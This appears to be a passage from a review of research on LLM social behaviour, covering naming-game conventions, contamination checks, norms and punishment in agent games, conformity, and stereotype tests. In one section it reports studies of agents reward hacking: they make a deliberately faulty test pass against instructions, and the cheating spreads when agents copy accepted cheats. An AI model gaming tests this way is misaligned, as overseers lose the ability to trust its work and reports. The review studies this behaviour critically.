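The finding that groups of models can agree without anyone directing them therefore holds despite both objections. The experiment doesn't show that models would form conventions without human examples, because all the models were trained on human text. Anagnou and Salge add that the researchers supplied the goal, and that formal theories already predict agreement when players earn points for matching. But points may not be necessary. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) ran a version without rewards, and groups of 24 GPT-4o agents still settled on one of three labels.

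### Copying a bias from a paper

A description of human behaviour in the prompt can change a model's choices considerably. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this in four studies with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024.

The first two studies used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which the prompt described as equal in value. In the first study, the prompt also included people's preferences, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The model chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was 10, both options had the same expected value, and 37.5% of runs followed people's preference by taking the sure amount. When it was 5, taking it halved the expected winnings, but 17% of runs still did.

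In the second study, the prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This is not evidence that people like Tenits more, since 12 is the larger amount. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o wrongly inferred a preference for the currency in every run. Each of these studies had 400 runs, half of which used the same reports with the currencies swapped.

The third study was about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The model could accept or refuse coin tosses that paid $6 for tails and cost between $2 and $7 for heads. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured loss aversion as

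$$\lambda=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{L_{\text{refused}}}+\frac{6}{L_{\text{accepted}}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{refused}}$ is the smallest loss the model refused and $L_{\text{accepted}}$ is the largest it accepted. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses $5 gets a $\lambda$ of 1.35. A value near 1 means that it gives losses and gains about equal weight.

Before choosing, the models received the results of a made-up experiment, in which people either avoided losses or readily risked them. The table gives the average $\lambda$ over 800 runs:

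| People in the made-up experiment | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 people who avoided losses | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 people who avoided losses | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people who risked losses | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 people who risked losses | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Both models followed the reported behaviour, and the size of the experiment made almost no difference.

The fourth study used abstracts from real reviews of research on loss aversion. After reading an abstract that reported a human $\lambda$ of 1.96, GPT-4o had a $\lambda$ of 1.79 and Qwen had one of 1.17. After an abstract that reported 1.07, GPT-4o's was 1.04 and Qwen's was 1.05. When the prompt contained the full papers, GPT-4o's $\lambda$ was 1.52 with the first paper and 1.08 with the second. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies when models read them.

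The prompt in this last study told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that obeyed should have been influenced by the abstract. This weakens the study as evidence about contamination. The runs without a paper are better evidence. GPT-4o had almost certainly seen many papers on loss aversion in training, yet its $\lambda$ in these runs was only 1.09. How much a model copies from a paper in its prompt may therefore not show how much it repeats from its training data.

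### Ways to detect or avoid contamination

It is easy to ask a model whether it is drawing on published experiments, and the answer sometimes reveals a problem. In informal trials in early 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. Most models said they had based their choices on published research.

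In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models forecast prices in a simulated market and checked whether the models already knew of the experiment. They searched the models' written justifications for keywords and asked each model about the experiment five times. Some models stated the published findings, in which human participants had produced price bubbles. A model can also use something it has learned without mentioning it, so finding nothing on either check would not rule out that it was drawing on the published experiment. Knowing the findings also doesn't determine how a model behaves, since a model that expects a bubble could either join in or try to avoid it.

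Researchers can disguise a known test by changing its labels. Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters used as labels with random six-character strings and, separately, rewrote the prompt in two other styles. Llama 3 groups still developed a collective bias, so the result probably didn't depend on memorised wording. However, the payoffs and the history stayed the same, so the models could still have recognised the type of game.

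Anagnou and Salge discuss another example, the El Farol Bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it isn't too crowded. In one experiment, shortening "El Farol Bar" to "Bar" did not change how GPT-4o agents behaved. What GPT-4o learned about the problem in training may not have affected the agents, or it may have affected them even without the name.

An entirely new game would be a stricter test, but it has to be worth studying, and researchers would need to test people to learn how they play it. It may also resemble an old game closely enough for familiar strategies to work. Researchers studying stereotypes can similarly invent social groups. A simpler option is to change a known test so that the usual answer is wrong, as in the story of the transparent bag, but a model can fail such a test for reasons unrelated to memory.

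Memorised wording may also show up in how well a model predicts the text of a test. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has 5%, it is 20. An unusually low perplexity suggests that the model has seen the text before, but common phrases also have low perplexity. A new description of a famous experiment can have high perplexity even if the model knows the experiment well. Researchers also need the token probabilities, which developers of closed models don't always provide.

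Barrie and Törnberg also mention sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. These tools might reveal activity linked to coordination games, but that activity does not necessarily affect how the model plays.

Controlling the training data addresses the problem most directly. A researcher could train one model with papers on the naming game and another without them, then compare how they play. This is expensive for large models, and the filter would have to remove summaries and paraphrases as well as the papers. The model trained without the papers would also still learn how people generally coordinate from ordinary stories and conversations.

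An easier method is to compare material published before and after the model's training data ends. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) did this with AI agents that tried to reproduce the results of ten economics papers, five published before the cutoff and five after. The agents did about equally well on both sets, but ten papers are too few to rule out a difference. The comparison also doesn't account for anything the model learned in later stages of training. This method can't be used for the naming game, which is much older than any of these models.

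Finally, researchers can repeat an experiment under identical conditions. If the groups end up with different words, the models were not all following a script that names the winner. They could still have learned how to play from publications. Tanaka shows how little knowledge such variation requires, using a simulation in which each agent has only a probability of saying each word. A speaker picks a word at random according to its probabilities, and the listener updates its probability $x$ of saying a given word to

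$$x'=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha y$$

where $y$ is 1 if the speaker said that word and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the listener reacts. If a listener is evenly split between "dog" and "cat", hears "cat", and $\alpha$ is 0.2, its probability of saying "cat" rises to 60%. Chance differences like this build up until everyone uses the same word. Which word wins varies between runs, even though the agents have no training data at all.

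Getting the same word in every run isn't evidence of memorisation either. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, the winner varied in groups of 8 agents, but "cat" won consistently in groups of 800, because a slight preference is enough to decide the outcome in a large group. Flint and colleagues found that in some such cases the group would also have kept the losing word if every agent had started with it. Researchers would miss this if they started every run with empty memories, so they should also vary the starting conditions.

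## Norms, conformity and punishment among models

In the naming game, an agent whose partner uses the wrong word can respond only through its own choice of word. People also enforce norms by praising, shaming, rewarding and punishing one another. Researchers have therefore given groups of models ways to reward and punish. They have also tested whether a single model gives in to a majority.

### Three tests for a norm

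Anagnou and Salge use three tests for a norm: whether group members' behaviour becomes more alike, whether this regularity disappears without rewards and punishments, and whether reruns can end differently. A regularity that persists without rewards and punishments can still be a norm if the same group enforced it earlier.

The rerun test is meant to rule out competition. Anagnou and Salge give the example of trading firms that race their rivals to react to price changes. Each firm's speed costs the others money, but every such market ends up as fast as technology allows, so the group never settles on one of several options. *Normative Feeling* (2024) found in a simulation that behaviour became more uniform under both competition and punishment, but only punishment led different runs to different outcomes.

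Anagnou and Salge count the shared word in the naming game as a norm because groups converge on it, partners affect each other's points, and reruns can end on different words. Very large groups that always choose the same word fail the last of these criteria. Testing whether the agreement depends on the points also raises a problem, since Tanaka's groups of GPT-4o agents still agreed on a label when there were no points to win or lose.

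### Giving, cheating and punishing

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a program pairs the agents at random. One agent in each pair gives up as many units as it likes, and the other receives twice that amount. The roles alternate and no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never give anything back to its donor. But donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. An agent therefore benefits from giving only if other agents treat generous agents better.

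If everyone always gives everything, the average holding is 15 units after the first round and doubles in each of the other eleven:

$$15\times2^{11}=30{,}720$$

If everyone always gives half, the final average is only about 394, and if nobody gives anything it stays at 10.

Vallinder and Hughes ran a donation game for ten generations of agents, five times with each of three models that are now old. After each game, the richest six agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Holdings fell over the generations in all five runs with GPT-4o. Some Gemini 1.5 Flash groups grew richer and then collapsed. Three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became much more generous. Those three had started with average donations of 50% to 54%, while the other two had started at 44% and 47%.

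Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that the same model can reach different outcomes under the same rules. When another test limited donors to seeing only the recipient's latest donation, which makes it harder to judge whom to reward, cooperation grew less in the Claude groups.

In another version, a donor could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, and their groups became much poorer. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, yet their groups became somewhat richer. So few punishments can hardly explain the increase. The prompt's warning that others might punish them may have made the agents more generous, or the increase may have been due to chance, since results varied widely between runs.

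The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a norm needs a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, looked for a metanorm in groups of seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent either took a test honestly for about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. In a discussion afterwards, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another.

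In two of ten runs, nearly everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheaters, on the grounds that the punishers were disrupting order. In two other runs, a cheater retaliated on behalf of another cheater. These results are closer to the opposite of the abstract's claim that the agents formed norms of punishing those who did not punish cheating. Groups of models can evidently punish in defence of a bad practice. But the prompt had told these agents that they were highly bold and vengeful, and groups with low levels of either trait rarely punished anyone.

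### Public goods and reasoning models

In a public goods game, everyone gains if all contribute, but each player gains more by letting the others pay. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. If agent $i$ contributes $c_i$ and its group has $N$ members, it earns

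$$\pi_i=(20-c_i)+\frac{1.6}{N}\sum_j c_j$$

In a group of seven, a contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Before contributing, each agent joined one of two groups. In one group, members received 20 extra tokens and could spend one token to either give another member one token or take three away from them. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment by Özgür Gürerk and others.

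| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Joined the group with rewards and punishments | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

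Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to free-ride. OpenAI's o1-mini fits this description and often wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned at greater length, which is hard to explain if reasoning itself causes free-riding, although the figures for high reasoning effort come from a single run. In Affonso's newer results, cooperation varied enormously between models from the same developer, which also suggests that something other than reasoning matters.

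People mostly punished, while every model mostly rewarded. The payoffs may explain this difference better than norms do. A reward moves one token from one player to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens, so a group whose members all reward one another loses nothing. The ratio of rewards to punishments also doesn't show whether the rewards went to the biggest contributors, as they would if agents were enforcing a norm.

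*Avalon-M1* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of removing punishment, by comparing a small model's contributions with and without it at different points in training. When players could punish, they contributed 94% to 97% of their tokens throughout. Without punishment, contributions fell from 81% at training step 100 to 31% at step 150, and only partly recovered later. The option to punish seems to have kept contributions high in the later versions, but the version from step 100 contributed most of its tokens even without it.

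### How much the payoffs decide

In these games, the experimenters choose the payoffs and often the goal. For example, Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to finish with as many units as possible. Anagnou and Salge object that such experiments show only that models can sustain norms when given something to gain or lose, not what models treat as important when nobody has told them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not set a goal, but they named the public goods game in their prompt, and the models may have known the game from published research.

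The objection is a good reason not to say that models form norms of cooperation by themselves. But the payoffs alone don't determine the outcome. In any single round of the donor game, an agent keeps the most by giving nothing, yet some Claude groups became generous, while other Claude groups and all the GPT-4o groups did not. The payoffs were identical, so these differences must come from the models and from chance. Researchers also set the payoffs in experiments with people, but, as Anagnou and Salge point out, we already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory.

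### Giving in to a majority

Conformity tests usually don't award points. They go back to the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had people judge the lengths of lines after several accomplices posing as participants had all given the same wrong answer. People often went along with the group.

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the group with lines of text stating that Participant 1 chose B, Participant 2 chose B, and so on. The model then answered as the last participant. The researchers tested four families of small open-weight models on factual questions that each model had answered correctly by itself. The more participants gave the same wrong answer, the more often the models gave up the right one. When the participants gave a random mix of wrong answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed.

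The models conformed more often when they had initially been less confident. Llama-3-8B also conformed more in subjects it was worse at, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects. Conforming more when unsure is sensible if other people's answers are evidence, and it doesn't require a wish to fit in. Part of the effect may simply be a response to repetition. The models conformed less when a single sentence reported that all the earlier participants had chosen B than when they read the answers one by one, although the group's opinion was the same.

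Frontier models conform too, like smaller and older models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked them the same question many times, with and without a made-up consensus, and found that the consensus shifted their answers.

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, which is following others because they may be right, from normative conformity, which is following them to gain approval or avoid conflict. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated the two with a question that has no right answer. A model takes part in a meeting of 20 people who are voting on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt says that the model privately prefers the apple, and that the colleagues it has asked prefer the banana. (Other runs swap the fruits.)

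The researchers then changed one sentence at a time:

| What the added sentence said | Models that conformed more (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named, not secret | 4 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 |
| The colleagues will keep working with the model | 4 |
| The colleagues have seen the room and noted its colours and lighting | 5 |

The named ballot hardly changed GPT-5.1's conformity, but a performance review increased it much more. Llama 3.1 8B's conformity did not change in any condition. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time with a named ballot, so the promise of future collaboration could not raise its rate.

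This design is more informative than the Asch-style test because the colleagues, their opinions and the number of mentions of the banana are the same for secret and named ballots. Repetition and the colleagues' knowledge therefore can't explain why a model changes its vote when others can see it. The model must be responding to what the prompt implies about their reactions.

A model may still conform because it has read many stories in which people give in when colleagues are watching. Anagnou and Salge accept this explanation and say that such a model has an "emulated stake", meaning that it acts as though approval matters because it learned from the writing of people who care about approval. The conformity is not a norm among models, since the colleagues are only text and can't react. The 120 answers per condition are also weaker evidence than they seem, because three of the six models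 ran at temperature 0 and would mostly have repeated themselves.

### A bad practice that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that read one another's work. The paper reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed each experiment's design and analysis in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway was cheating through reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how work is graded.

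Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which assigned no points but stated that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

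Among agents that saw a record of a teammate's cheating being accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models from OpenAI and two small open models also cheated more after seeing accepted cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The planted cheat may not account for all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test.

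### Norm or imitation

Vaid interprets the results as agents following a "descriptive norm", psychologists' term for what people see others doing. Anagnou and Salge use stricter tests, and the evidence for a norm in their sense is weak.

Approval increased copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the approval came from an automatic check, not from the other agents, and copying was also common without it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Most agents also copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate). The cheat gave the agents working code for a test that no honest solution could pass, which explains much of the result without any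 social reasoning.

The cheating also didn't last well. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These results fit imitation, encouraged by apparent permission, better than they fit a norm.

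Imitation could still help norms last. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that newcomers adopt norms by watching whom others punish, and that they pick up the habit of punishing too. The closest thing to such punishment in Vaid's experiments was a warning from an honest agent. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated despite a warning. The warning may have worked partly by providing information, since it named the faulty test. In another experiment, a note stating that the test was faulty halved copying by GPT-4.1.

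### Agents on a live social network

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, nobody assigned points for cooperation. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 148,000 agents there, reports that they enforce norms. When automated posts about a digital token flooded the site, 305 of 886 posts discussing them in other communities were complaints. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports that posts containing instructions drew more warnings in reply than other posts did. Manik and Wang identified instructions by keywords such as "run" or "should" and warnings by keywords such as "risky", and they had no data on whether any agent changed its behaviour.

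Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, looked at 1.3 million posts and found little sign of enforcement. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, the obvious way to punish a bad one. Agents returned one another's attention in 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Much of what the agents had in common came from instruction files they downloaded from the site every 30 minutes, and behavior shared only because agents follow the same instructions isn't a norm. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in their checklist.

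It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting alone. A security flaw let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to distinguish autonomous posts from human-influenced ones by their timing, because the agents' software runs them at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. A result below 0.5 suggests a schedule, and one above 1 suggests human involvement. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

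The method probably misses some autonomous agents. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at random one time in five would score about 0.89 and fall in the ambiguous group. Still, a complaint about spam on Moltbook could easily have come from a person, or from an agent whose owner had asked it to complain.

Even if we knew who wrote what, these studies could show only that agents behave alike and sometimes object. They can't show whether the objections sustain the behaviour, because nobody tested what happens without them and there was only one Moltbook to observe. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of such systems with the agents' ability to reward and punish one another switched off. They would measure what the agents do next rather than what they say, since an agent can apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

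## Word association and forced-choice tests of stereotypes

To find stereotypes that don't show in answers to direct questions, researchers have adapted psychologists' indirect tests for language models.

### Sorting words against the clock

The most widely used indirect test is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. It measures how quickly people sort words using two keys. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used an IAT to study how people see Straattaal ("street language"), a variety of Dutch with many words from languages such as Sranan and Papiamento.

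Participants first practised sorting Straattaal words, such as *doekoe* (money), from standard Dutch ones, and then sorting names, such as Mohamed and Martijn, by whether they suggest a migration background. In the main part of the test, words and names alternated and each key had two meanings, so the left key might mean both "Straattaal" and "with a migration background". Later the names switched keys, so that "Straattaal" shared a key with "without a migration background".

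People usually respond faster when the two categories on a key seem to belong together. The score is

$$D=\frac{M_{\text{unexpected}}-M_{\text{expected}}}{SD}$$

where each $M$ is the average response time with one arrangement of the keys and $SD$ is the standard deviation of the response times. Someone who averages 900 milliseconds with the unexpected arrangement and 700 with the expected one, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 0.8. Mistakes count as slow responses. The 83 participants averaged 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, so they strongly associated Straattaal with a migration background.

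Response times don't work for models, so researchers need something else to measure.

### Direct questions

Researchers can test a model for stereotypes by asking it directly. The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, does this with short scenes that often leave out the information needed to answer. For example, a question might ask which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. GPT-4 got 98% of such questions right in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, according to *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026).

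These scores show that the models don't name a culprit when the text gives no grounds for naming one. The scores don't measure what a model does when it has to choose, or when the question doesn't look like a test of fairness.

### Pairing words with names

Bai and colleagues introduced the written word-pairing test, in which a model puts one of two names or group labels, such as Julia or Ben, beside words like "wedding" and "office". If $N(s,X)$ is the number of words of type $X$ that the model pairs with name $s$, the score is

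$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

Suppose Julia gets three wedding words and one office word, and Ben gets four wedding words and six office words. Three quarters of Julia's words and six tenths of Ben's then fit the stereotype, so the score is

$$\frac{3}{4}+\frac{6}{10}-1=0.35$$

A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall bias, and −1 means every pairing goes against it.

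*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) uses a slightly different score, which divides by the number of words of each type. The same answers then give $3/7+6/7-1=0.29$. The worked example in Bai and colleagues' paper also divides this way, although their formula doesn't. The difference is small here, but it is a reason not to compare scores from separate studies too closely.

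Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using 33,600 different prompts. On average the models showed a bias on 19 of the 21. The exceptions were names of Asian and Hispanic origin, on which the models showed no bias, and sexual orientation, on which they favoured gay people. The bias was strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion. Larger models tended to be more biased.

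In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". Assigning each word by coin flip would produce this result about once in 65,536 attempts. In another example, it paired five of seven humanities subjects with "girl" and five of seven sciences with "boy". This result would be weak evidence on its own, since coin flips would give ten or more stereotyped pairings out of 14 about 9% of the time.

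That first result may reflect the way English uses "black" and "white" for bad and good things that have nothing to do with race, as in "a black mood". The models showed less bias when Bai and colleagues used names of African origin instead of the word "black", which suggests that this usage accounts for part of the effect.

Direct and indirect tests also give different results for other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", regardless of language.

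### From word pairs to decisions

Bai and colleagues also tested whether models make decisions that fit the same stereotypes. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. In a similar test, it tended to recommend a White candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. The eight models again showed a bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though it was weaker than in the word pairings. They refused to answer in about 20% of the decision tests but never in the word tests.

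To link the two tasks, the researchers had GPT-4 do both in a single prompt. They then fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+0.986\,b$$

where $b$ is the word-pairing score and $p$ is the probability of a decision against the disadvantaged group. Each extra unit of bias multiplies the odds of such a decision by $e^{0.986}\approx2.68$. One unit is a large step, since it takes a model from neutral to completely stereotyped. If decisions were evenly split at a score of 0, a score of 0.35 would raise the share of biased decisions to about 59%, and a score of 1 would raise it to 73%.

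This is good evidence that GPT-4's word associations and decisions are related within one prompt, but weaker evidence that the associations cause the decisions. GPT-4's word pairings were already in the text when it made its decision, so it may have just continued the pattern. Running the decisions in separate conversations would rule this out, but would make it harder to match each decision to a score.

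Bai and colleagues found less bias when GPT-4 judged one person at a time with "yes" or "no". It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100%. When a model must assign two roles to two people, it can't approve every pairing, so even a slight preference determines who gets which role. The researchers also suggest that training may contribute, because developers often tune models on people's choices between two answers.

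Single judgments also showed bias. GPT-4 answered "yes" to unfavourable roles 85% of the time for members of disadvantaged groups and 59% for others. For favourable roles, the figures were 97% and 93%.

### Reasoning before answering

These models are now old, and none reasoned at length by default. Apsel and Jones ran the word test on newer models, with and without reasoning, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. The table shows the average scores.

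| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The scores fell by about 69% for OpenAI's models and for Claude, but hardly changed for Gemini and Llama. The Claude result is better evidence that reasoning caused the drop, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared two different models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no built-in reasoning setting, so they asked it to think step by step.

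The effect was largest for race and guilt, followed by gender and career, and was close to zero for skin tone and body weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words like "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have common meanings unrelated to people, so a model that reasons about the task may not detect a stereotype to avoid.

They tested this idea with words that have no link to social groups. "Restore" and "cause" are both neutral in meaning, but "restore" tends to appear near pleasant words and "cause" near unpleasant ones. When models had to choose between such words, their pairings followed these patterns. Reasoning didn't significantly change the scores, so it evidently doesn't weaken word associations in general. Apsel and Jones think reasoning may bring in values that developers trained into the models, and these would apply to race and gender but not to neutral words like "restore".

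A model can score lower without having weaker associations. On Apsel and Jones's measure, a model that gives every word to Ben scores 0, and one that alternates between the names will usually score close to 0. They didn't analyse the models' written reasoning, which might have shown whether the models recognised the test and deliberately balanced their answers.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) uses the length of a model's reasoning as a substitute for reaction time. o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B wrote more reasoning tokens when a task required pairings that went against a stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed inconsistent or reversed results, which Lee and Lai attribute to safety training that made it flag or reject sensitive pairings. Measuring reasoning length is closer to the human IAT than counting pairings, but a model may also write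 more because it comments on the stereotype, not because the pairing is harder for it to process.

### Stereotypes in open-ended stories

Le Jeune and colleagues had models write stories instead of making forced choices. Each prompt set one characteristic of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model made up the rest. The 23 models wrote about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words each, in ten languages. Three other models then recorded the main character's age, job, education and other characteristics.

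The researchers looked for combinations that came up unusually often. For a given characteristic $a$ and another characteristic $b$, they calculated

$$\text{lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. In total, 1,580 combinations had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype.

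Every model produced harmful combinations, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with around 200 harmless ones. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts, 12 linked Jewish characters to finance, and three linked women to administrative jobs. Larger and more capable models did no better. Instructions to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful combinations, but instructions to write diverse and inclusive characters did not.

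The harmful combinations a model produced depended heavily on the language of the prompt, and about half appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. Models generally produced more harmful combinations about a group in languages whose speakers treat that group as a minority. Christians were an exception, as models produced more harmful combinations about them in the seven languages where they are the majority than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that "Christian" evokes a different kind of person in each language, such as a working-class immigrant from Latin America in English.

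These results show that stereotypes also appear when the model doesn't have to choose between two groups. But a writer who is told only one thing about a character has a reason to make it matter to the plot, so people might produce similar combinations, and the study has no human-written stories for comparison. The counts also depend on the raters, who were all in the UK and nearly 90% White, and who may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

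### "We are" and "They are"

People also tend to favour their own group over others, even when the groups are arbitrary. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) looked for this tendency in 77 models, including GPT-4 and many small open ones. Each model wrote 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

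Among the 56 models that simply continued these words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of the "We are" sentences would be. In human-written text from the web, the figures were 68% and 70%. Models tuned on people's preferences tended to show less of both biases.

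The training text affects these biases. After Hu and colleagues trained three families of small models on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats, the two figures rose from 86% to 361% and from 83% to 550%. When they removed the positive tweets about "us" and the negative ones about "them" before training a small GPT-2 model, its biases stayed near or below their original level.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 25,395 sentences from two collections of real conversations with chatbots. The models' odds of a positive sentence were 80% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and their odds of a negative one were 57% higher after "They are". The users' figures were 86% and 158%, so users showed a stronger bias against "them" than the models did. Hu and colleagues note that users' own messages may have influenced the models.

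The check against conversations makes it unlikely that the bias is only a product of an odd prompt, but it doesn't show that a model identifies with a group. Companies and clubs often begin descriptions of themselves with "We are", and they seldom describe themselves unfavorably. A model that has learned this pattern will write positive sentences after "We are" whichever group "we" refers to, and it may do the same when a user wants help with an advertisement.

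### Knowing a stereotype and relying on it

The word-pairing prompt has a similar problem. It gives no information about Julia and Ben except their names, and no option to decline. Someone who rejects the stereotype but wants to give a sensible answer has little else to base it on.

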